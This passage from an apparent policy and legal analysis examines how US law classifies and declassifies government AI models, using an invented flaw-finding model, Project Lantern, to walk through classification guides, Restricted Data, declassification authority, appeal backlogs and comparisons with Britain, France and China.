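| Element | Level | Reason | Secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the model | Unclassified | No damage that the official can describe | Does not apply |
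| Abilities | Unclassified in general terms; Secret for named products it can break into | Attackers would learn where to look | For each product, when its maker fixes the flaws, or 1 March 2037 |
| Test results | Unclassified on public tests; Secret on the agency's list of flaws | Detailed results would reveal the flaws | For each flaw, when its maker fixes it, or 1 March 2037 |
| Training data | Unclassified for public code; Secret for the list of flaws | The list would help attackers directly | For each flaw, when its maker fixes it, or 1 March 2037 |
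| Training method | Unclassified | The technique is already public | Does not apply |
| Weights | Secret | Whoever has the file could find flaws that are still open | When makers have fixed every listed flaw and an outside developer has published weights with an equal score on a named public test, or 1 March 2037 |

If a cell lists both an event and a date, whichever comes first applies. Much of the project is public from the start, and the rest becomes public as the danger passes.

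A busier official might instead write one line: "All information concerning Project Lantern is Secret for 25 years." Employees would then have to treat all six elements as secret until 2052. An engineer could not publish a paper about using a well-known technique on the project. The model's scores on public tests would be secret, as would the fact that its training data included code anyone can download. Even if manufacturers had fixed every flaw by 2029 and public models had become far better at finding new ones, the weights would stay secret for another 23 years, and outsiders would not know to ask for a review.

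Officials have a serious argument for the single line. Facts that are harmless separately can be damaging together, and a rival that knew the original model, the method and the list of public code might be able to rebuild most of Lantern. The order's rule on compilations already deals with this. If the combination reveals something new and damaging, the official could classify a document that puts those facts together and leave each fact public on its own.

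Later officials can correct a bad guide. Agencies must periodically review their guides against an up-to-date assessment of the likely damage. They must also add the rulings of the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which hears appeals against refusals to declassify. ISOO reports that, under the procedures of August 2026, the panel's staff will require agencies to confirm that they have added these rulings. One successful appeal over a model's test results could therefore lead other agencies to declassify similar results.

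### When a model might be Restricted Data

None of these time limits applies to Restricted Data, the nuclear information that the Atomic Energy Act makes secret from its creation. The Act covers this information no matter who produces it, so a model could be covered even if no agency had owned it or trained it on secrets.

In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson suggest that a model's weights could be Restricted Data if they contain nuclear weapons information that members of the public could retrieve. If the developer can stop the model from revealing the information, perhaps only the answers containing it would be secret. A company that hosts a model can filter its answers, but nobody can reliably filter them once people have its weights. By this reasoning, a government that wanted to publish a model would have to judge it without the filters that made it safe to use in-house.

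Zhang and Henderson rely mainly on a court case from 1979. Howard Morland, a writer, had used interviews and public sources to piece together an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, and the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print it. The government argued that the article contained concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", and a judge temporarily blocked publication. Language models also combine scattered public facts, so Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that courts would treat a model's bomb-making instructions as Restricted Data.

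A person breaks the law only if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that the information will be used to do so. The judge in 1979 seems to have assumed that the second condition was met once the government had shown that the article could do harm. Zhang and Henderson argue that a court might treat AI developers the same way, especially those that have publicly warned of nuclear risks from their models. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (November 2024) reported that one such developer was testing its model with the government. Such testing helps a company find these risks, but it also makes it harder for the company to claim ignorance.

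The legal argument has weak points. The government dropped the *Progressive* case because a ruling would no longer have made a practical difference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that the Supreme Court therefore missed a chance to rule on whether making information "born secret" violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

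Weights may be easier to restrict than Morland's article. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, because they instruct a machine and do not express ideas to people. The paper compares them to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. In a 1990s case about encryption software, an appeals court declined to treat object code as protected speech, though the ruling does not bind other courts. Critics could reply that a language model's main function is to produce language, so its workings and its expression are hard to separate.

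It is also unclear what it would mean for weights to contain a nuclear secret. Zhang and Henderson raise the possibility that only the weights responsible for the nuclear information would be secret, but engineers have no reliable way to identify them. A model that has memorised no weapons data might still work out a design when asked. If that ability alone made a model Restricted Data, every sufficiently good physics model might eventually qualify. Zhang and Henderson wonder whether restricting information is still the right tool when ordinary people may soon have such models, and suggest focusing on later steps towards a weapon.

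The question is simpler when a weapons laboratory deliberately trains a model on Restricted Data. If users can extract the data, the Atomic Energy Act almost certainly applies.

### Proposals to classify AI research

Some writers want to extend secrecy to AI research itself, including work by universities and companies. Executive Order 13526 does not cover research that the government neither owns nor controls, so this would need a new legal basis. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that governments and developers may need to stop people publishing the most dangerous algorithmic discoveries. It lists possible precedents, including the Atomic Energy Act, export controls on weapons technology and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government keep a patent application secret.

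The best argument for such secrecy is that better algorithms could defeat other safeguards. Governments can try to control dangerous AI by tracking the large numbers of specialised chips needed to train it. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that humans learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient training methods exist. If someone published such a method, people might be able to train a dangerous model on a few chips that no inspector would find.

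Mark and Scher add an example from the Second World War. In 1940, physicists in the United States chose not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Withholding one result may have slowed the German programme considerably. But it worked partly because the Germans made a mistake, and a government could not count on the thousands of people now working on AI to make a similar one.

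Mark and Scher also set out the main legal obstacles. Courts would probably treat a ban on publishing research as a prior restraint, meaning a government restriction on speech before it happens. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The government would find this hard to show for a paper whose dangerous use might be years away. Congress would have to pass a law clearly giving an agency this power, because existing emergency laws were written for other purposes.

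The agency might then be too slow. Mark and Scher calculate that approval to collect information from AI developers could take up to 208 days under ordinary procedures, and they want Congress to exempt AI rules from several of these steps. These exemptions would speed up decisions but also remove some of the public comment and outside review that might catch needless secrecy.

The practical objection is more serious. Mark and Scher acknowledge that AI has much lower barriers to entry than nuclear weapons. Much of the basic physics of the atomic bomb was public, but builders also needed materials that were very hard to get. As new algorithms reduce the need for chips, a government would have to rely more on secrecy alone, and more people could rediscover the secret on their own computers. Classification is therefore more plausible as a way to delay the spread of a few specific discoveries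 than to contain AI research in general.

Even a narrow classification scheme could make it harder to release government models. Weights can reveal some of the methods behind a model, so classifying one of those methods would give officials a reason to keep the weights secret even when the training data was harmless and the model's abilities were ordinary.

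## Who can declassify a model

The end date in a classification guide is only a deadline for declassification. Executive Order 13526 requires officials to declassify information as soon as it stops meeting the standards for classification. A model classified until 2037 could therefore become public in 2030 if someone with the authority decided that disclosure would no longer damage national security. But the order doesn't say how often anyone must check, and few people have that authority.

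### Inside the agency

Under the order, as published by the Information Security Oversight Office, the official who signed Lantern's guide in March 2027 can declassify the model only while serving in the same position and holding original classification authority. If that official is promoted to another job, the successor can declassify it, but only if the successor also has original classification authority. A supervisor of either official can declassify the model on the same condition, and can overrule them.

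The engineers who work on Lantern can't declassify it, even if one of them marked the weights Secret, because that engineer was only following the guide. But they can challenge the classification, and few other people will know enough about a secret model to do so. The order says that people with authorised access are "encouraged and expected" to challenge a classification they believe in good faith is wrong. This includes people outside the agency, so it should cover a contractor's cleared staff. The agency must protect challengers from retribution and offer them a review by an impartial official or panel.

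The agency head, or the senior official in charge of classified information, can also give other people written authority to declassify, even if those people don't have original classification authority. Most of them specialize in reviewing documents, so they would have to rely on Lantern's engineers to tell them what the weights might reveal.

The agency head can overrule all of these people, and in exceptional cases can release information that still meets the standards for classification if the public interest outweighs the damage. Reclassifying information that the government has properly declassified and published is much harder, because the agency head must find, among other things, that the government can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention. Published model weights could hardly be recovered that way, so publishing a model is irreversible in law as well as in practice.

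In the 2024 fiscal year, 19 agencies told the Information Security Oversight Office that they had 1,661 officials with original classification authority. Of these, 694 could classify information up to Top Secret, 963 up to Secret and four only up to Confidential. The Moynihan Commission reported about three times as many officials for the 1990s. Each official can declassify only what they, their predecessors or their subordinates classified, so perhaps three or four of the 1,661 could declassify Lantern.

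Officials who have the power may still be unwilling to use it. Besides the four officials who had made no decision in nearly 15 years, ISOO's inspectors found several at another agency who had made none in over a decade. ISOO concluded that many holders don't need the authority. Some of this inactivity is harmless, since agencies that mainly read other agencies' secrets have little to decide. But an official who has never declassified anything is unlikely to declassify an AI model.

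Leaving a model classified is also easier to defend than releasing it. An official who releases Lantern has to predict that nobody will do serious damage with it, while one who does nothing can cite the order's presumption that information still meeting the classification standards needs protection. The order allows penalties such as suspension without pay for officials who wrongly keep something classified, but someone would first have to show that the official broke the rules knowingly, wilfully or negligently. That is hard to show when the decision depends on a prediction.

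Few agency employees have the job of looking for candidates for declassification. Agencies reported the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff whose main duty was declassification. Only 48 of these worked on ad hoc declassification, which would probably include an agency's own decision to release a model.

### Officials who can overrule an agency

The Director of National Intelligence oversees the CIA, the NSA and the other US intelligence agencies. The director can declassify information about those agencies' sources, methods or activities, or order the agencies to declassify it. The director must first consult the head of the agency the information came from but doesn't need that person's consent, so the director could declassify an NSA model over the NSA's objections. The executive order gives the NSA no formal appeal, although its leaders could ask the President to intervene. The director's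 power covers only information related to intelligence, so it wouldn't extend to an Army model trained on tank repair records.

ISOO's director can require any agency to declassify information that it has classified in violation of the order. The director could use this power on a model that an agency had classified to hide its poor performance, for example. The power wouldn't help much with a classification that was lawful but overcautious. The agency head can appeal the director's decision to the President through the National Security Advisor, and the model stays classified during the appeal.

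ISOO's director also has to know about the model. If an agency puts it in a special access programme, which has tighter controls than ordinary secret work, the agency head can limit ISOO's access to the director and one other employee, or to the director alone for the most sensitive programmes. A director working alone probably couldn't judge whether a weights file still needed protection without a machine-learning expert.

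ISCAP, the interagency appeals panel, is the only one of these bodies that an outsider can appeal to. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, and the offices of the intelligence director and the National Security Advisor. The CIA can add a voting member when a case involves its information. The panel also hears appeals from insiders who have challenged a classification. If it overrules an agency, the agency's head can appeal to the President, and the information stays secret during that appeal.

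An appellant must go through the agency's own procedures before appealing to the panel. The panel won't take a case that is before a federal court, or one that a court or the panel has reviewed in the past two years. AI develops quickly, so a model that was kept secret for good reason at the first appeal might have public equivalents well before anyone could bring a second.

### The President

The President is the final level of appeal in this system and can also act without an appeal. *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025), a publication of the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, describes how President Biden ordered agencies in September 2021 to review their records on the September 2001 attacks and disclose as much as possible. A similar order could cover AI models. A president could also share a model with an ally while keeping it secret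 from everyone else. In *Presidential Authority to Permit Access to National Security Information* (2017), the Congressional Research Service considered it more likely than not that presidents are presumed to have the power to disclose secrets to foreign agents.

Lawyers usually trace the President's power to the Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base that repaired nuclear-armed submarines. The Navy denied him a security clearance, largely because of his criminal record, and he lost his job. The Court ruled that a board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying the clearance. In reaching that decision, it wrote that the President's authority to classify information and control access to it comes mainly from the Constitution and exists "quite apart from any explicit congressional grant".

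Some lawyers take this to mean that the President has almost complete control over classified information. The Department of Justice has told the Supreme Court that the President's authority to classify comes from Article II of the Constitution, which sets out presidential powers. Others read the case more narrowly. Louis Fisher of the Law Library of Congress studied how more than 180 judicial decisions had used *Egan* and found that people often misunderstood it, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2009). The dispute was about what a statute allowed the board to do, and the Court said judges are reluctant to intrude on military and security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

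The narrower reading is closer to what the Court decided, but the difference hardly matters for a model like Lantern, because its secrecy rests on an executive order, which a president can amend or replace, and no statute forbids the President from releasing it. The difference would matter if Congress passed a law on declassifying AI models and a president refused to follow it.

It is less clear whether the President has to follow any procedure. In July 2017, President Trump tweeted about ending "massive, dangerous, and wasteful payments to Syrian rebels". The *New York Times* asked the CIA for records of the programme, and the CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had any. The newspaper sued, arguing that the President had declassified the programme's existence by disclosing it.

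The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, ruled for the CIA by two votes to one in *The New York Times, et al., v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2020). The majority thought that the President's remarks left doubt about what he meant and never mentioned the CIA. It also knew of no authority for a president declassifying something inadvertently, and wrote that "declassification, even by the President, must follow established procedures". Chief Judge Katzmann dissented because he thought the tweet could only be an acknowledgement of the payments. A trial judge in Washington had ruled against the CIA over the same tweet, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2021.

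The court's sentence about procedures may be less strict than it sounds. The court was dealing with an offhand remark, and no president had signed anything. It cited Executive Order 13526 for the procedures, but the order sets out no steps for the President. Nor does it name the President among those who can declassify, although a president could claim to qualify as the supervisor of every official who classifies. The case therefore gives little guidance on a signed order that skips the usual consultation with agencies. In 2022, Trump claimed that a president can declassify a document "even by thinking about it", which is hard to reconcile with the ruling.

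In practice, the President would need a written order to declassify a weights file. A president can disclose a fact by saying it aloud, but a weights file contains billions of numbers, too many to read out. Someone has to copy the file off a secret network, and the staff who guard that network will want to see a document authorising it.

The same problem arises when a president delegates the power informally. Reuters' *Trump says his acting spy chief is free to declassify records* (2026) reports that on 1 July 2026 Trump said Bill Pulte, then acting Director of National Intelligence, had wide permission to declassify records. In DiMolfetta's *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (2026), a former official warned that Pulte "could declassify a lot" if he didn't care about "blowing up cyber exploits" or getting people killed. If an intelligence director relied on such a remark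 to demand the release of the Army's tank-repair model, the Army could reasonably ask for the permission in writing. The warning also shows that hasty declassification is a risk, since an official could publish a model like Lantern while power stations were still running the faulty software.

### Congress

Congress can disclose secrets without the President's agreement, but it almost never does. Under the Senate's rules, its intelligence committee can vote to publish classified information it holds if it finds that doing so would serve the public interest. The committee must consult the Senate's leaders and then notify the President, who has five days to object in writing. If the President objects, the full Senate decides in a closed session. The House has a similar procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its intelligence committee used the procedure in January 2018, when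 it voted to release a memo about FBI surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. Trump supported the release and declassified the memo himself, so the case didn't test what happens when a president objects.

A congressional committee can publish only what it has, which might include a report on what Lantern can do but would rarely include the weights. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1972, however, the Supreme Court held that this protection didn't cover Senator Mike Gravel's arrangement with a private publisher to print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Releasing a model publicly online looks more like that arrangement than like a speech in Congress. Congress's power to disclose is therefore much better suited to revealing that a model exists, or that it failed a safety test, than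 to releasing the model.

Disclosure by Congress may also leave the information formally classified. The Second Circuit repeated an earlier warning that judges won't treat a CIA secret as officially disclosed just because Congress has released it. The CIA could therefore keep refusing to discuss a model that a Senate committee had publicly described.

Congress can also order a review by law. A 2022 law required the Director of National Intelligence to "appropriately" declassify information about the September 2001 attacks, which left the director to decide what was appropriate. The stricter COVID-19 Origin Act of 2023 gave the director 90 days to declassify all information on possible links between the virus and a laboratory in Wuhan, and allowed deletions only to protect sources and methods. President Biden signed it but said he would release as much as he could consistent with his constitutional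 authority to protect national security. The director then published a short summary report rather than the underlying intelligence.

A law could order the release of a particular model in the same way. A president who objected might rely on the broad reading of *Egan*, but Congress would have a reasonable answer. *Disclosure of FISA Opinions*, a Congressional Research Service report on the secret rulings of the court that oversees intelligence surveillance, concludes that the two branches share authority over national security information and that neither has exclusive power. The agency's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2017) also points out that a Supreme Court opinion before *Egan* suggested Congress could set its own classification procedures, subject to executive privilege.

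### Models that contain nuclear secrets

Congress has already set its own procedures for nuclear weapons information. The Atomic Energy Act governs Restricted Data, the nuclear information that is secret from its creation, and the executive order says that nothing in it overrides the Act. If Los Alamos trained a model on Restricted Data, neither the Director of National Intelligence nor ISCAP could release it under the order.

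The Department of Energy decides whether to declassify Restricted Data. Under the Atomic Energy Act, it must regularly look for Restricted Data that it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and declassify it. If the data relates primarily to the military use of nuclear weapons, such as how many the United States has, the Defense Department must also agree. If the two departments disagree, the President decides. Lawyers dispute whether a president could declassify Restricted Data without going through either department. Under the narrow reading of *Egan*, this is doubtful because Congress has specified who decides.

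The two departments can also move information about the military use of weapons into another category, called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, the information is still classified. It becomes easier to share within the military, but it doesn't become public after 25 years, as other records may.

Members of the public can suggest that the Department of Energy declassify a subject, but if it refuses, they cannot appeal to an independent panel. A small amount of nuclear data could therefore make a model much harder to release. If an agency trained a model on 10,000 ordinary secret reports and ten that contain Restricted Data, the Department of Energy would have to be satisfied that nobody could extract the nuclear data, even if every other agency wanted to publish the model.

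### When a model has several owners

Officials call an agency's recognised stake in information an equity. An agency with an equity is entitled to be consulted before the information is released, and the agency where the information originated usually decides whether to declassify it. A model can involve many equities because its training data may come from many sources, and NSPM-11, the 2026 White House memorandum on AI in national security, directs agencies to share data and models with each other.

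Suppose the Army trains a model on its own reports, CIA reports on foreign weapons and NSA intercepts. If someone requests the model, the Army must refer it to the CIA and the NSA. An agency can't black out its own share of a weights file, so any agency that refuses in effect vetoes the release of the whole model. If five agencies each agreed to a release 80 percent of the time and decided independently, all five would agree only about a third of the time.

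An agency can also hold up a release by not replying. When old records reach automatic declassification, the order says an agency loses its claim if it fails to decide within one year of a referral from the National Declassification Center, or within three years of a referral from another central facility. The order sets no such penalty when someone requests a newer record, or when an agency wants to release its own model early. The best remedy is to limit the number of equities in each model by recording whose data goes into it and leaving out data that adds little.

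Allies are harder to overrule. The order protects information that a foreign government gave the United States in confidence or produced jointly with it under a confidential arrangement. A model that American and British agencies trained together could therefore be foreign government information from the start. Security agreements usually require the ally's consent before the United States declassifies what the ally provided. Some require secrecy for more than 25 years, and the Secretary of State decides when to open negotiations to change those. The President could lawfully override an ally in many cases, but the ally might then share less intelligence.

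Companies have no say over whether the government's secrets stay classified, but they may own the model. Declassification removes only the legal protection that comes from national security. Under the order, agencies must release declassified information unless another law justifies withholding it, and several laws protect trade secrets. One exempts them from release under the Freedom of Information Act, and another makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose them without legal authority. In 1984, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation if it discloses trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential.

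The contract determines what the government can do with its copy of a model. Under the Pentagon's standard rules, the government can generally publish software that a contractor wrote entirely at public expense. If the company and the government shared the cost, the government can at first use the software only for its own purposes. For commercial software, the government normally gets the same licence as other customers, unless it negotiates a better one. Lawyers haven't settled how these categories apply to model weights, but a licence to run a commercial model is very unlikely to include the right to publish it.

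A company keeps its rights to a closed commercial model after an agency fine-tunes it. The new weights file still contains most of what the company built, so publishing it would give away the company's product. The agency could instead publish its training method or its declassified data. If the agency kept its changes in an adapter, the small separate file described earlier, it could give the adapter to the company, which could then offer the improved model to customers.

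Company rights are much less of a problem if the agency starts from an open-weight model whose licence allows people to publish altered versions, as Lantern's might. A government that wants the option of publishing a model later therefore needs to choose such a model, or pay for publication rights in the contract, before training starts. A company will probably charge far more for those rights once the agency depends on its product.

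### Britain, France and China

In Britain, France and China, the body that classifies information usually also decides when to declassify it. The three countries differ mainly in how long information can stay secret and whether an outsider can challenge its secrecy.

| Country | Who decides | How long secrecy lasts | Can an outsider appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The department or agency that created the information | No standard expiry date; departments normally send historical records to the National Archives by 20 years but can keep some longer | Yes, to the Information Commissioner and then a tribunal, but the intelligence agencies are exempt |
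| France | The authority that classified the information | Usually 50 years for defence secrets in the archives, and longer for some | Partly; people seeking archives can go to an advisory commission and then to court |
| China | The body that classified the information, or one above it | Normally up to 10, 20 or 30 years, depending on the level, with extensions | There is no independent panel for declassification |

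In Britain, the outcome of a request for a model would depend heavily on which part of government held it. Someone could use the Freedom of Information Act 2000 to ask the Ministry of Defence for a model that predicts equipment failures. The ministry could refuse on national security grounds, but the Information Commissioner and the tribunal could examine whether the public interest favoured release. The Act doesn't apply to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and it exempts information that GCHQ supplies to other departments.

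France has an independent commission that advises on declassifying defence secrets when a French court or the chair of certain parliamentary committees asks for information. Ordinary citizens can't take a case to it, and the authority that classified the information makes the final decision. Since 2021, French law has also let intelligence services withhold records of their operational methods beyond 50 years, until those methods lose their operational value. A model that a service kept using and updating might therefore stay secret indefinitely. Information that would help someone build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons never becomes public.

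China's time limits look fairly short by comparison. Its Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, also requires government bodies to review their secrets every year, which US rules don't require for most classified information. But those bodies can extend the limits, and outsiders can't easily check whether the reviews take place. People can request government information and sue if they don't get it, but state secrets are exempt, and Chinese courts generally accept an agency's statement that the information is a state secret.

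## The routes to release and how long they take

In the United States, classified information can become public when an official decides to release it, a deadline passes, or someone outside the government asks for it. The people who wrote the declassification rules had documents in mind. A diplomatic cable released after 25 years is still useful to a historian, but an AI model may be out of date within two or three years.

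The table below lists the main routes. The staff figures come from the Information Security Oversight Office and are full-time equivalents for the 2024 fiscal year.

| Route | Who starts it | Deadline | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary release | An official with authority to declassify | None | 48 |
| Automatic declassification | Nobody; the date takes effect by itself | End of the year in which the record turns 25 | 390 |
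| Systematic review | The agency or the National Archives | None | 45 |
| Mandatory declassification review | A requester who can describe the record | One year for the agency's decision | 97 |
| Appeal to ISCAP | A requester whom the agency has refused or ignored | None for the panel | 23 |
| Freedom of Information request | Almost anyone | 20 working days, which agencies often miss | 539 |
| Recommendation by the Public Interest Declassification Board | The board or members of Congress | None | No separate figure |

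The other 242 of the 1,384 declassification staff did work such as handling court cases and checking former employees' manuscripts for secrets.

### When an official acts or a date arrives

Discretionary release can be the fastest route. For Project Lantern, the invented model that finds flaws in power-station software, the responsible official would conclude that publication no longer risked damage, consult any agency with a stake in the model, and sign a written decision. Security staff would then copy the file off the secret network. This could take a few days if everyone agreed. Broad permission can come even faster, as DiMolfetta showed in reporting President Trump's remark about his acting intelligence director.

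This route depends on someone choosing to start it. The text of Executive Order 13526 published by the White House does require agencies to review their classification guides periodically and publish an unclassified report on the results. Such a review might lead someone to look at Lantern again, but the order set a deadline only for the first review, which was due within two years of the order taking effect.

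Classification ends at the date or event set in the classification guide, without a new decision. If manufacturers fixed every flaw on Lantern's list and an outside developer published an equally good model in 2029, the weights would stop being classified that year. But they would stay on a secret network until someone published or requested them.

After someone requests a model, the agency can also classify it, either for the first time or again. It can do so only if the government has never disclosed the information, the information meets the usual tests for classification, and a senior official takes part in or directs the decision.

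### Automatic declassification at 25 years

Under automatic declassification, records of permanent historical value lose their classification on 31 December of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them. For a version of Lantern from March 2027, that would be 31 December 2052.

Several rules can push the date back. An agency may treat related records spanning up to ten years as a single block, and the 25 years then run from the newest record. If the agency filed a decade of Lantern versions together, the 2027 version could stay secret until the end of 2062. An agency can also get up to five extra years for electronic media with obsolete software or hardware, according to *Declassification* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations. Lantern might well qualify, since a machine that runs it could be hard to find by 2052.

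Exemptions can cause much longer delays. An agency head can exempt specific information if its release "should clearly and demonstrably be expected" to do one of nine kinds of harm. Those most relevant to AI models are:

- impairing an intelligence method that is in use, available for use or under development
- helping someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction
- impairing US code-making or code-breaking
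- impairing the use of state-of-the-art technology in a US weapon system
- revealing current vulnerabilities in infrastructure related to national security.

Lantern would qualify under the last of these only if power stations still had the flaws in 2052. An NSA model would be more likely to qualify, because the agency could argue that an old method was still available for use even if nobody had used it for years.

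Exempt records normally become public at 50 years. Information can stay secret longer if it would reveal human sources or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, or in other "extraordinary cases". ISCAP must formally approve keeping anything secret beyond 75 years. None of these rules apply to Restricted Data.

An agency must propose an exemption between five years and one year before the deadline, and ISCAP can refuse it. The regulations don't allow exemptions for general categories of information or types of document, so an agency couldn't exempt every weights file simply because it was a weights file. It would have to explain what the weights would reveal. But it could ask to exempt a whole series of files if their contents "almost invariably" met the standard.

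Exempt records then go to systematic review, in which the agency, or the National Archives for records in its custody, looks at them again. This review has no deadline, and priority depends partly on how much interest researchers have shown. The Knight First Amendment Institute blames decades of delay in releasing historical records largely on referrals, because each agency that receives a file may send parts of it to others. A model would enter this process only after 25 years, when it would interest mainly historians.

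### Whether anyone would keep the weights

The 25-year rule covers only records that the government has judged permanently valuable. A weights file may not be one of them, and it may not legally be a record.

The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which agencies received in August 2026, covers models but doesn't mention weights. Under the guidance, algorithms, models and code written by or for an agency are likely to be federal records. Unmodified commercial software is not, so the copy of o3 at Los Alamos probably isn't a record.

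It is less certain that a fine-tuned model is a record. Modified commercial software becomes a record when the changes are significant enough that "the coding is unique". The better reading is that the new weights are a record, because they determine what the model can do. But fine-tuning usually doesn't change the program that runs the model, so an agency could argue that the coding is the same as before.

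Even then, the agency may not have to keep the weights for long. Agencies follow records schedules, approved by the National Archives, that set how long to keep each kind of record. The National Archives places AI software developed in-house under a general schedule that lets agencies delete it after a set period. Unless the agency arranged something different, Lantern's weights would probably be a temporary record and be deleted long before 2052.

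An agency can destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. If engineers made the 2028 version of the Lantern model by fine-tuning the 2027 version, the agency might claim it could delete the 2027 file immediately. If the agency kept a temporary record for more than 25 years, the record could stay classified until its scheduled destruction date, or longer if the agency still needed it.

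A secret training set could sit in storage for decades with no date for its deletion or automatic declassification. An agency can't destroy federal records without an approved schedule, and the general schedules don't yet cover data kept solely to train AI. The rule that automatically declassifies records after 25 years doesn't apply to unscheduled records. Classified records held by contractors can get stuck in the same way until an agency decides whether they are permanent federal records.

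Some old models may survive because agencies don't always delete records on time. In a survey reported in the Office of Government Information Services' *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman* (2026), 46.6 percent of agencies said that while answering information requests they had found records they should already have disposed of. It would be safer, though, for the National Archives to require agencies to keep at least one version of each important model permanently, along with the software needed to run it.

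### Requests from outside the government

To start a mandatory declassification review, a requester describes a record well enough for the agency to find it with reasonable effort. The agency has one year to decide. If it refuses, the requester has 60 days to appeal to a higher official in the agency, who should normally decide within 60 working days.

The requester can then appeal to ISCAP. An agency can't prevent this by staying silent, because the panel can take a case if the agency has made no initial decision within a year or hasn't decided an internal appeal within 180 days. These rules are from the eCFR's *Appeals of agency decisions denying declassification*, as of June 2026.

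A request for "all secret AI models" would fail because it is too broad, so the requester has to know about a particular model. If that model's existence is classified, the agency can refuse to confirm or deny that it has it. The review also excludes some intelligence agencies' operational files, which Congress has exempted from search. Intelligence agencies need only consider requests from individual US citizens and permanent residents, so a university or newspaper would have to ask an employee to make the request.

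The regulations call for a line-by-line review, after which the agency releases whatever parts it can, but it would have to release or withhold a weights file as a whole. If the agency refuses to release a model, it does not have to review it again for two years.

Agencies are supposed to decide a Freedom of Information Act request within 20 working days, and the requester can sue if they don't, but the Act exempts properly classified information. The Congressional Research Service considers the Act of limited use for declassification, except where information no longer meets the standard for secrecy. Judges can examine classified records privately, though they usually defer to an agency's prediction of harm. A lawsuit is more likely to produce a contract or a test report than a set of weights, because an agency can black out the secret parts of a document. A requester who sues also gives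 up the appeal to ISCAP for the time being.

The offices that answer these requests have been losing staff. The Office of Government Information Services found that full-time Freedom of Information staff at 25 departments and agencies fell by 16 percent between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, while backlogs grew by 27 percent. The State Department lost 26 percent of its staff.

The Pentagon might be able to declassify a model and still refuse to release it if Congress passed a proposal described in CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. The proposal would let the defense secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information", which is unclassified material that the government still restricts.

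### The queue at the appeals panel

ISCAP decided 14 mandatory review appeals in the 2024 fiscal year, about as many as in previous years, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. The panel closed another 44 without a decision because they didn't meet the requirements or the appellants had withdrawn them. It received 34 new appeals, and about 1,200 were pending.

There are three ways to estimate how long the backlog would last at these rates:

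- **Decisions only.** At 14 a year, the panel would take about 86 years to decide the 1,200 existing appeals.
- **Decisions and closures.** Together these removed 58 appeals in the year, which would clear the existing ones in about 21 years.
- **Decisions and closures, less new arrivals.** The queue shrank by only 24 appeals overall, so emptying it would take 50 years.

The 21-year figure is probably the relevant one for someone filing a new appeal, because later appeals would join the queue behind theirs. It assumes that the panel takes cases in order and keeps closing many without deciding them. In fiscal 2024, however, the panel decided appeals numbered 2014-030 and 2015-002, which suggests shorter waits of about ten years. The new appeal procedures of August 2026 may change the pace.

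Appellants who get a decision often win. The 14 appeals covered 33 documents. The panel released 20 in full and six in part, and withheld the other seven.

These results are a poor guide to an AI model's odds of release, because appealed documents are not a representative sample of classified documents. Agencies had generally already refused to release them, which removed the easiest cases and would lower the success rate. But people who keep appealing for years tend to choose documents they expect to get released, which would raise it. Many of these documents are also old, which makes them much easier to release than a recent weights file would be. One of the 2024 cases concerned US involvement in Laos in 1961, and another concerned Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War.

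The documents that the panel released in full averaged seven pages, while those it released in part averaged 43. The sample is small, but a longer document is more likely to contain something that still needs protection. A model trained on thousands of reports is more like the long documents, and the panel couldn't release part of its weights the way it releases part of a document.

Insiders may get an answer sooner. In the same year, the panel received and decided an appeal from someone at the NSA who had authorised access to the information and had challenged its classification. The panel upheld the classification but required the NSA to mark more precisely which portions were classified. Although this is only one case, it suggests that an engineer working on Lantern could get a ruling while the model was still in use.

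### Recommendations by the Public Interest Declassification Board

The Public Interest Declassification Board can draw attention to a record that has stayed classified for years. It has nine members, five appointed by the President and four by the leaders of Congress. It can recommend that the President release a record, on its own initiative or at the request of a congressional committee or committee member. In its report on 2025, the board noted that both chambers of Congress had made such requests.

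The Public Interest Declassification Board's work on the 9/11 Commission's records shows how slow this can be. The board took up the records at a public meeting in May 2021 and wrote to the President that year. The record of the commission's interview with President Bush and Vice President Cheney was released in November 2022. Its appeal number suggests that someone had been trying to get it since 2012. Interviews with five other people, including the former CIA director George Tenet, were still secret in September 2026, according to the board's *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026). The board had written to President Trump in June, and ISCAP was reviewing the remaining records. A recommendation from the board can therefore lead back to ISCAP, which has 1,200 appeals waiting.

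The board tried to make the job manageable by asking for a summary of the President's intelligence briefings rather than the briefings themselves, because several agencies would have had to review a large volume of highly sensitive records. Anyone trying to learn about a secret model could similarly ask for a short report on its abilities before asking for the weights.

### Using AI to speed up the reviews

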